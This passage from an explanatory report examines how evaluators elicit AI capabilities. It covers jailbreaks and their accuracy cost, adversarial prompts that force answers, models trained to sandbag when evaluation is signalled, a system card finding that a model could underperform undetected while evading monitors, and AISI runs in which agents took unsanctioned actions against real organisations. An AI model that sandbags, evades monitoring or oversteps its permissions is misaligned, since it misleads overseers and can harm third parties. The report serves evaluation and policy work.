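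Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer wrongly when a sentence in the prompt indicated an evaluation. They varied the wording of that sentence and tested the model on wordings it had not seen, so it could not rely on a fixed phrase. The model answered 85% of questions correctly without such a sentence and 4% with one. Grafting recovered 99% of this difference in accuracy, compared with 10% for a random direction, and did not harm the model's honest answers.

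The 4% score alone would have shown that the model was deliberately underperforming. Guessing would score about 25%, so a model that scores 4% must be recognising many of the right answers in order to avoid them. A model that aimed for 25% would be harder to detect.

The edit also worked much less well when Le and colleagues trained a model to underperform in freely written answers, where the underperformance was spread over many words instead of appearing at a single answer letter. In three of four training runs, they found no edit that both recovered the ability and kept the text fluent.

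## Adversarial prompts and the accuracy of the answers they produce

An adversarial prompt doesn't change a model's weights or how it computes its activations, so the original model can produce any answer the prompt elicits. The score can still be misleading because the prompt may elicit worse answers than the model is capable of, or may itself contain the answers, and an evaluator who tries many prompts will tend to report one that scored well by chance.

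### How breaking a refusal can spoil the answer

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers often counted a jailbreak as successful if the model merely stopped refusing. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can be misleading. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for one simple method, but when Souly and colleagues tried it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. A program that only looked for refusal phrases rated answers 0.48 higher than human judges did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

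Two experiments tested 37 jailbreaks where refusals could not interfere, to separate a model's willingness to answer from its ability. One gave forbidden requests to Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training, and the other gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions from MMLU. The jailbreaks that best overcame ordinary models' refusals tended to lower both the quality of Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's accuracy. The MMLU sample had only 171 questions, so small differences between individual jailbreaks mean little, but both experiments show the same trend.

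Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with checkable answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless mathematics or biology questions, either through a standing instruction or by fine-tuning them on refusals. They then broke the refusals with eight kinds of attack and calculated

jailbreak tax = (accuracy before − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy before.

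"Before" means before the model learned to refuse. The jailbroken accuracy counts only questions the model answered, so remaining refusals do not lower it. But some attacks got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions, and the answered questions may have been easier or harder than the rest.

The loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The 70-billion-parameter model originally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Under an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, it lost 91% of that accuracy and solved about 8% of the problems. An evaluator who saw only the jailbroken answers would have concluded that the model could hardly do school mathematics.

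The model kept the ability when it learned to refuse. Cancelling the standing instruction restored its accuracy, and fine-tuning it to answer again recovered most of it. Its accuracy on unrelated subjects had hardly changed. Nikolić and colleagues also tested refusals that a developer had trained into a model. They reworded mathematics problems to mention crimes or weapons until Claude 3.5 Haiku refused them. Under jailbreaks, its accuracy on these problems was up to 26% lower than on similar problems about unicorns and magic potions.

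### Smaller losses in stronger models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. The table shows both models' accuracy in per cent, with the jailbroken figures averaged over all 28 prompts.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
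|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| WMDP-Bio (biology) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Most of the loss for Opus 4.6 comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four tests, it lost only 3.5% on average. For Haiku, the percentages understate the loss because they don't correct for guessing. Its accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell by a third, but guessing would score 25%, so it lost 27 of its 57 points above chance, or nearly half.

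Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models. The difference may come from the choice of attacks. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 hide the question in a cipher, which stronger models are better at decoding. When Zhu and colleagues read transcripts from three models, they found that successful decoding was closely associated with correct answers. A stronger model has less of an advantage when the attack makes the request itself unclear.

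The strongest attack in the study leaves the question in plain words and targets the filter that guards the model. It got past the filter 92% to 100% of the time and lowered the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort by about 2%. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

A poor answer to a jailbreak is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The evaluator can apply the same jailbreak to harmless questions of similar difficulty. If the model does badly on those too, the jailbreak probably caused the poor answer.

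To correct a jailbroken model's score for the accuracy lost to the jailbreak, an evaluator would have to know which harmless test resembled the dangerous one. Averaged over all the models that Zhu and colleagues tested, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% of its original value on WMDP-Bio and by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires more reasoning. If a jailbroken model scored 40% on dangerous questions, the corrected estimate would be 45% with the first figure and 51% with the second. It is therefore safer to look for a jailbreak that does little damage to accuracy than to correct the score.

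### Prompts that contain the answer

A prompt found by automatic search can also dictate the output. *Was it Slander?* (2024) gives an example in which the target output for GPT-2 was "Your face is ugly". A search algorithm found a random-looking mixture of English words and Japanese characters that made this sentence more probable than a direct request for an insult did. If the target had been the correct answer to a test question, GPT-2's answer would have been marked correct whether or not the model had learned anything about the subject. Che and colleagues call this answer-forcing. Such a prompt fails the reasonable-prompt test because it provides what the evaluator meant to measure.

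When the answer is short, even a very short adversarial string could carry it. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) compares the number of strings an attacker can write with the number of outputs she might want. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵃ strings of a tokens and Vᵗ outputs of t tokens. If V is 32,000, there are 32,000 one-token strings, while a multiple-choice question has perhaps four answers. This count does not prove that a suitable string exists for a particular model.

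The usual remedy is to require one prompt to work on many questions, as Che and colleagues did in all their experiments. A string that always pushes the model towards option C scores 25% on a test whose correct answers are spread evenly over four letters. The score can be higher only if the model distinguishes the questions or the string stores a separate answer for each. A long string could store many answers, as Feng and colleagues calculated for the biology test, but a search that doesn't use the test questions can't determine which answers to store.

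Even so, a universal prompt can exploit what the questions have in common. Researchers used to test language models' factual knowledge by having them complete sentences, such as one that ends just before a person's place of birth. They treated the score as a lower bound on what the model knew, and they searched for better prompts using a separate set of facts. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) found that all the existing search methods picked up regularities in the search facts and used them to predict the test facts. For example, if 40% of the people in a collection were born in London, a prompt that makes the model answer "London" every time will score 40%. Testing on separate facts does not prevent this when both sets share the same regularity.

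The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) notes that optimised prompts can "retrieve" facts even from models with random weights, which have not been trained on any text. An evaluator can therefore use such a model as a control, running the same prompt search on it and measuring how far its score rises. However, a model with random weights may be unable to use patterns that a trained model could follow, such as a tendency for the longest option to be correct. A model that can process language but was not trained on the subject, like the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, is a stricter control.

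### Choosing the best of many prompts

How far luck inflates the best score depends on the number of prompts and questions. Suppose an evaluator tries 50 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests each on 100 freshly drawn questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. On average, the largest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so she should expect her best prompt to score about

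50 + 2.25 × 5 ≈ 61%.

The table gives the expected best score for other numbers of prompts and questions, again with a true accuracy of 50% for every prompt.

| Prompts tried | 100 questions each | 400 questions each | 1,600 questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 16 | 59% | 54% | 52% |
| 50 | 61% | 56% | 53% |

Using the same 100 questions for every prompt reduces the effect, because an easy set raises all scores together. If half the variance in the scores is shared, the expected best score falls from 61% to 58%.

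Real prompts also differ in quality, so the top-scoring prompt is usually better than average as well as lucky. If the true accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the measurement error, the best observed score will be about 66%. The true accuracy of that prompt will be about 58%, so its measured improvement over the average is twice the real one.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much choosing prompts by their score inflates that score. They had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a new version whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher. Two widely used prompt-optimisation programs also overstated their gains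 with 16 questions, one by up to 26 points and the other by up to 7.

After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions improved on the one before. So even when the recorded scores rise steadily, most of the changes may have done nothing or made the prompt worse.

Evaluators can remove this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another. They need the second set even though prompt search doesn't train the model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the bias comes from choosing and scoring on the same data, not from the model learning that data. The second set must be large enough. When Hu and Tang used 64 held-out questions to check a loop's reported gain, the average bias disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. An evaluator who dislikes the result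 and goes back for another prompt is now selecting on the second set too.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting the questions many times and averaging the results, so that the estimate depends less on any one split. In its experiments, reporting the winning prompt's score could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default. But in each split, the method takes a weighted average over the shortlist instead of picking the best prompt. With the weights in the main experiments, a prompt that scores 60% counts only about 11% more than one that scores 50%. An evaluator looking for a model's limit would therefore do better to test the top prompt once on new questions.

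An evaluator who chooses prompts using a small question set can get an inflated score for a mediocre prompt and miss a much better one. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that prompt rankings change substantially when the question set is small. In experiments from *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), prompts chosen on a few examples beat a randomly chosen prompt only about 56% of the time for most model sizes.

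Choosing a different prompt for each question inflates a score much faster. When Souly and colleagues counted only the most successful jailbreak for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three models, although no single jailbreak scored above 0.74. The higher figure is a fair estimate of what an attacker could achieve by trying every jailbreak and recognising the best answer. On a multiple-choice test, a score chosen this way would be nearly meaningless, because with enough different prompts the model will eventually give every option, including the correct one.

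### Testing a helpful-only model instead

With a helpful-only model, the evaluator can ask each question in plain words, so the model has no cipher to decode and she does not need to search for a string that breaks its refusals. The controls in *The Jailbreak Tax* support this approach, since fine-tuning the models to answer again preserved accuracy that some jailbreaks destroyed. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to helpful-only models for harmful tasks with checkable results, such as those in cybersecurity.

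An evaluator still has to choose ordinary prompts carefully. On harmless science questions, without a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort scored 59.1% when the prompt asked for an immediate answer and 92.4% with the best of ten ways of asking. Removing refusals would not have closed that gap, because the questions gave the model nothing to refuse.

A helpful-only model may also differ from the released model in more than its refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) says that a model without safety measures should be at least as capable as the released one on uncontroversial subjects. But it notes that developers do not always produce such a version during development, so they may have to make one for the test. An early version may lack later training that improved the released model, and a specially made one may have lost skills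 in the process, as happened when the auditing team removed refusals.

Developers and evaluators can compare the released model with the helpful-only model on harmless questions, which both will answer. If the helpful-only model does worse, its score on dangerous questions is probably too low as well. Equal scores are less conclusive, because the extra training could have damaged performance only on the dangerous subject, where the released model refuses to answer. A jailbreak that does little damage to accuracy makes it possible to compare the models on that subject too. If the released model scores higher under the jailbreak than the helpful-only model does on fresh questions, the helpful-only model's score understates the released model's capability.

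A helpful-only model's score may overstate what an attacker could get from the protected product. Zhu and colleagues tested a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 on multi-step biology tasks that required tools. It scored 58.6% with plain instructions and about 35% on average under nine jailbreaks. The result is preliminary, and a more skilful attacker might lose less accuracy. The model itself can score at least 58.6% on these tasks, and the drop to 35% shows only how much these particular jailbreaks impaired its performance.

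## Altered models in the reports of developers, government testers and regulators

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI could not rely on the models' refusals to prevent misuse, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away and then train the models further on a dangerous subject. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a rigorous assessment of such a release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. OpenAI therefore trained and tested harmful copies before the release.

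### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss for biology and hacking

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a method it calls malicious fine-tuning. It assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect training data on a dangerous subject, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. The team simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods, starting from a nearly finished version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b.

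They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. With some adjustment of the settings, the altered copy kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. In the auditing game, training against refusals had lowered most scores, so the damage seems to depend at least partly on how the evaluator removes the refusals.

For biology, the team trained the copy to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it public and internal collections of biology questions. In early experiments, the model had been furthest from human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. METR (2025), a research organisation that reviewed the method for OpenAI, recommended training data that more closely resembled the test of this skill. OpenAI used its earlier model o3 to insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained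 the copy to find them.

The team trained the copy on 264 hacking exercises, mostly at school and college level, with a terminal and web access. They kept the professional exercises for the final test and used a separate collection to decide when to stop training, so that choice did not inflate the final score. They also blocked websites that contained solutions.

Training greatly changed the biology scores. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained copy beat an expert baseline of roughly 20%. On ProtocolQA, the test of finding mistakes in protocols, the copy still scored below the experts' 54%. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but did worse on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the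 copy did about as well as o3 on average.

Training made almost no difference to hacking performance. The copy's score on the professional exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model broke through any of the five simulated networks without hints.

The comparison models did not get the same treatment:

| Comparison model | How OpenAI prepared it |
|---|---|
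| o3, biology | Helpful-only version |
| o3, hacking | Released version, which refused 0.7% of the time |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, biology | No extra training; jailbreaks and repeated sampling where they refused |
| Perplexity Deep Research, biology | Used as a stand-in for DeepSeek R1 with web browsing |

Wallace and colleagues say that they lacked the capacity to train every comparison model and therefore underestimate the worst case for the other open models. The jailbreaks may also have made those models' answers worse. Both problems exaggerate the lead of gpt-oss over models that people could already download. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to the danger, and this bias does not weaken that conclusion because it makes the added danger look larger.

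### What follows from the gpt-oss scores

These scores bear most directly on one of the four claims that a capability score may support, the claim about what someone able to train the model could achieve at a stated cost. OpenAI trained the model and described the attacker it had in mind.

The scores are much weaker evidence of the abilities gpt-oss had before it was altered. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to browsing. Removing refusals reveals abilities the model already has, while browsing adds outside information. The exercises in correcting protocols could also have taught the skill that ProtocolQA measures. Separating these effects would require testing the helpful-only copy, which had only its refusals removed, without browsing, then with browsing, and then after the biology training. The study reports some results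 for that copy, so part of this comparison is possible.

To decide whether to release the weights, though, OpenAI needed an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even with this training, gpt-oss-120b did not reach the level OpenAI calls High in biology or cybersecurity. In biology, High means that the model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The argument is that o3 is below High and the trained copy is, on the whole, below o3.

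Outsiders can check the second step more easily than the first. METR notes that o3 had already exceeded expert baselines in three of four biology evaluations, so beating experts on most tests was evidently not enough to count as High. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them, its reasons for them, or how it set them.

METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI limited it to recommendations that could be carried out in 14 business days with obtainable data, and reviewed METR's account of the work before publication. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR counts eight and considers the request for clear criteria only partly addressed.

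A determined attacker might have got further in biology than Wallace and colleagues, who concede that their training dataset was fairly small and that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might help more than reinforcement learning did. They have some evidence that restoring documents would not bring an easy gain. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology data in pre-training, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. But halving the data is a mild form of filtering, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of documents that gpt-oss never saw.

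The failed hacking training is harder to interpret. The original model never refused these exercises, so removing refusals could not raise its score, and it had already had extensive reinforcement learning. Training on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 did not help, and choosing among several proposed next steps did not help much either. None of the alternatives added more than four points. This is what one would expect if the model had little untapped capability. However, Wallace and colleagues report that it misjudged time limits, mishandled tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. They used only simple scaffolding, and better scaffolding might correct some of these errors.

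Extra attempts would also raise the score. Wallace and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. An attacker searching published software for flaws on her own computers could perhaps make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures against a live network would probably expose her. The same score therefore implies different dangers for the two kinds of attack.

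### Why developers usually stop at removing refusals

Developers rarely report this kind of training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight companies disclosed about eliciting capabilities from particular models. It lists helpful-only versions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. It lists scaffolding, tools, repeated attempts and prompt engineering for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no helpful-only version. It found no mention of elicitation for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. It lists no fine-tuning on the tested task for any of the eight companies.

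The list records only what companies disclosed, so some may have done more. The disclosures can also be vague. OpenAI said that it applied custom training, scaffolding and prompting to GPT-5 "where relevant", but did not specify which evaluations used which methods. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a low biology score came from a model that was still refusing questions.

One of several reasons the gpt-oss study gives for limiting such training is that attackers may not have access to the weights. OpenAI keeps o3's weights private, so Wallace and colleagues treat the helpful-only version as a stand-in for the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking the model or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. If attackers can't train the weights, a task-trained copy represents an attacker who doesn't exist. This reason is fair as long as nobody steals the weights and the developer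 doesn't sell a fine-tuning service for the model.

The other reasons are practical. Training takes staff and computing time, and preparing good data on a dangerous subject requires experts. Wallace and colleagues also left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from High and a little more training was unlikely to change this.

These reasons don't address sandbagging. Cedar and Oak in the auditing game kept underperforming after training had removed their refusals, and a helpful-only version of a model that hides its abilities might do the same. Developers can look for signs of this in transcripts. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model, quotes an account of one such check, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability evaluations for refusals, deliberate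 inaccuracy and low effort. The transcripts came from two partly trained versions of the model, the final version, and a helpful-only version.

A pooled sample gives limited assurance about any single version. If each of the four versions contributed 250 transcripts and all 250 from the final version were clean, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. More seriously, the check works only if the model doing it can recognise underperformance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag in evaluations undetected when pushed to evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. They don't show that Astra does so on its own initiative, but they make a clean transcript weak evidence that it doesn't.

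The case for training a model on the tested task is therefore stronger in 2026 than it was for gpt-oss, at least for catching a model that holds back. But the altered models in the 2026 examples below have their refusals or filters removed, and the reports describe no training on the tested task.

### One model in two configurations

A product's score can differ from its underlying model's because of its safeguards, even when the model's capabilities are the same. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same new model. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners.

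Mythos 5 and Fable 5 use the same model, so if Mythos 5 completes a hacking task, the model behind Fable 5 can too. A Fable 5 user might not get the same help, however, because the safeguards might block it. An evaluator would have to attack Fable 5 itself to find out. The inference is less direct for a helpful-only version made by further training, because the developer must also argue that the training left the relevant skills intact.

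Anthropic tested a helpful-only version and the fully trained version of Claude Opus 5 on running an influence campaign. The helpful-only version stayed well below the capability needed to run one autonomously, and the fully trained model continued to refuse. The refusals show how Anthropic's training affects the model's response to harmful requests, but it is the helpful-only version's failure that suggests the model couldn't have run the campaign even if it had complied. That conclusion depends on how well the test elicited the model's capabilities.

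OpenAI ran its main safety tests of GPT-6 Astra on the model without the safeguards that surround the finished product. Its jailbreak tests also attack the model directly, and OpenAI says they measure only one layer of protection. But its tests of how the model treats users under 18 included the protections for that group. The system card therefore contains scores for both the model alone and something closer to the product, and readers have to check the description of each test to tell them apart.

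OpenAI rates Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. It says that, "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This describes what the model can do under favourable conditions that an ordinary customer doesn't have. OpenAI says it protects against misuse by combining the model's trained refusals with classifiers, offline detection and action against abusers. Judging how dangerous the product is therefore requires measuring both the model's capability without safeguards and how often attackers get past them.

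### Government tests with the classifiers off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also switches off safeguards to measure a model's limits. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers disabled, and reported on 28 September 2026 that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In such an attack, the intruder tampers with something the victim relies on, such as a software package.

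Each completed attack shows that Astra could carry it out under simulated conditions. Turning off a classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't have taught Astra to hack. But completing attacks more often than the earlier models doesn't show that Astra is better at them. A model may complete few attacks because it fails at them or because it seldom tries. Suppose two models each succeed in half of their attempts, but one makes an attempt in 40% of runs and the other in 10%. The first would complete an attack in 20% of runs and the second in 5%, although they are equally capable. To measure capability, the evaluator would have to ask the model to carry out the attack.

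The released product might behave differently because its classifiers interrupt an attack or because OpenAI trained the model further after AISI received its copy. An evaluator can separate these effects by repeating the simulations on the released weights, first with the classifiers off and then with them on. The first run would show the effect of any later training, and the difference between the two runs would show the effect of the classifiers.

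An earlier AISI result has the same limitation. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-stage company break-in by itself in two of ten attempts, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. It adds that the result comes from a controlled research environment and doesn't translate directly to the public version. Two successes in ten attempts show that the model could complete the simulation, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

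Removing safeguards can make the test itself dangerous. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models and found that in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had switched off some safeguards to test the models' maximum capabilities, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not explicitly told them what was off limits.

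The incident can't show whether the missing safeguards caused the behavior. The agents also had internet access and no explicit prohibitions, either of which could have mattered as much. To find out, an evaluator would need to change only the safeguards between runs, in an environment sealed off from the real internet.

### What counts as enough elicitation

Google DeepMind's standard calls for effort comparable to that of a motivated bad actor but does not specify how an evaluator should match it. The most detailed official answer is in the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. The chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods to reduce the risk that an evaluation misses a capability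 or that the model deceives the evaluator. It lists fine-tuning among these methods, along with prompts, scaffolding, tools and more computing time for each answer.

The chapter requires evaluators, at a minimum, to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and to match the way the model will actually be used, including its scaffolding and tools. Testing what a lone novice could do with gpt-oss would therefore call for a different amount of training than testing what a well-funded laboratory could do. The second requirement addresses another kind of underestimate, which occurs when a developer tests a bare model and then sells it inside a far more capable agent.

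The chapter also says evaluators should have, as appropriate, access to the model's activations and to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and calls for enough engineering support to find software faults and refusals that artificially lower scores. Developers must also give independent evaluators similar access, with some exceptions.

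The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, and the experts who led its drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends that researchers choose a suitable baseline, decide in advance how they will analyse the results, run a pilot study and keep test material out of the data used to improve the score. They should also fix gross failures before drawing conclusions, and record both successful and unsuccessful attempts. The techniques listed in the protocol are prompts, tools, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and having several copies of a model work together, none of which changes the model's weights.

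The Code's elicitation rules address scores that are too low. A developer could satisfy them by fine-tuning on material very close to the test, and the resulting score might be poor evidence of the original model's knowledge. The Code covers this problem only in general terms, by requiring evaluations to be internally and externally valid. AISI does more to prevent inflated scores by insisting on baselines and on avoiding leaked test material. A study that followed both documents would include the attacker's fine-tuning and a control showing how much that fine-tuning alone raises a score.

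Neither AISI nor the Code specifies when an evaluator should stop trying to draw out more capability. AISI leaves some choices to the evaluator's judgment and says that its norms for writing prompts and building scaffolding are still evolving. The Code calls for developers to add a safety margin for capabilities that the evaluation may have missed, which seems sensible, but it doesn't specify how to calculate one. If scores keep rising each time an evaluator improves a method, she has good reason to widen the margin.

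### When an old score lapses

Developers also alter models after testing them. Suppose a model scores 40% on a hacking test in March, and its developer trains it for two more months before release. The score still shows what the March version could do, but the released version may do better because of the extra training, or worse if that training was for something else.

The Code requires a developer to update its report to regulators if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. Examples include material changes in capability through further training, new tools or more computing time per answer, and new evaluation methods that make the old result look wrong. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the update and the accompanying new assessment before it puts the changed version on the market. It must also update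 the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

Covering tools and methods matters because a score can become outdated while the weights stay the same. GPT-4 Turbo's success on one class of software flaws rose from 5% to 71% with better scaffolding alone. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to its system card for Astra about dots, a product made up of always-on agents built on the model. A rule that counted only further training would give no reason to reassess such a product, even though an agent that runs continuously may do things the same model can't do in a single conversation.

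The Code's test is slightly circular, because a developer usually has to run an evaluation to learn whether a capability has changed materially. The Code partly solves this by requiring lighter, often automated, tests at set points during a model's life, which can show when a full assessment is due. But if these tests use only simple prompts, they could miss a new skill that appears only after a little fine-tuning.

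Company frameworks have instead used fixed triggers for evaluation. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for improvements in how well developers use it. Both companies evidently added time-based triggers because effective compute alone could miss gains from small amounts of training and better technique.

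### Borrowing a result from another model

A developer can avoid some testing by arguing that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model's capabilities do not exceed those of the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes a similar comparison with the company's Opus and Mythos models. OpenAI argued in much the same way that gpt-oss fell below o3.

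The Code permits this only if the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences, on lightweight tests of general and dangerous capabilities. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. If the reference model later loses its status as safe, the developer has six months to find another or to assess the new model in full.

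Such a comparison is fair only if the tests bring out about the same share of each model's ability. Rankings changed when researchers gave unrelated models the same preparation, so a new model that scores lower as released may overtake the reference model after fine-tuning. A developer that relies on the reference model's result could fine-tune both models on the same small set of examples and compare them again. The comparison was more reliable than usual for gpt-oss, because OpenAI fine-tuned the model it wanted to clear and still found it mostly below o3, which had no such fine-tuning.

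### Whether training compute is a good trigger

The European Commission uses training compute to decide when someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider. Its July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original model. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. For a model trained with exactly that many, the threshold for modifiers would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

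Very little fine-tuning comes anywhere near this. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights, the size of those in the auditing game, on a million tokens would then take

6 × 70 billion × 1 million ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations,

or about one eight-millionth of the Commission's line. Yet a single solved exercise, far shorter than a million tokens, was enough to restore the abilities that Cedar and Oak had been hiding. Training only 100 of a model's weights closed up to half of the gap to full fine-tuning in another experiment.

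Even the attacker in the gpt-oss study might stay below the compute threshold. If a graphics processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a million dollars buys about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fifth of what someone modifying a model at the systemic-risk level would need to reach the threshold. These prices and speeds are only illustrative, and an attacker with several million dollars could cross it.

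Elicitation without training doesn't count towards the threshold. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A modifier could therefore make a model perform like one trained with far more compute without adding to the total that the Commission counts.

More training compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. OpenAI's extra training in hacking barely improved gpt-oss, and long runs of reinforcement learning can leave the range of problems a model solves almost unchanged. Since small amounts of compute can also change a model substantially, the amount used is a poor guide to whether an old capability score still holds.

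The Commission, however, had to decide who should carry a provider's legal duties, and a threshold low enough to catch every revealing fine-tuning run would also catch a shop that trains a chatbot on its product descriptions. Compute is a practical measure because a modifier can usually calculate it beforehand. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter still warn that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations may soon cover hundreds of models, and they ask the Commission to explore thresholds based partly on capabilities.

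If the threshold for treating a modifier as a provider is high, small changes depend on the original developer's assessment. If the developer tested a copy fine-tuned with as much skill and money as likely attackers have, that assessment probably covers a customer's small training run. If it tested only the released version, or only a helpful-only version, a training run costing a few dollars could bring out an ability that nobody has assessed, and under the one-third rule the person who did it would have no duty as a provider to look for that ability.
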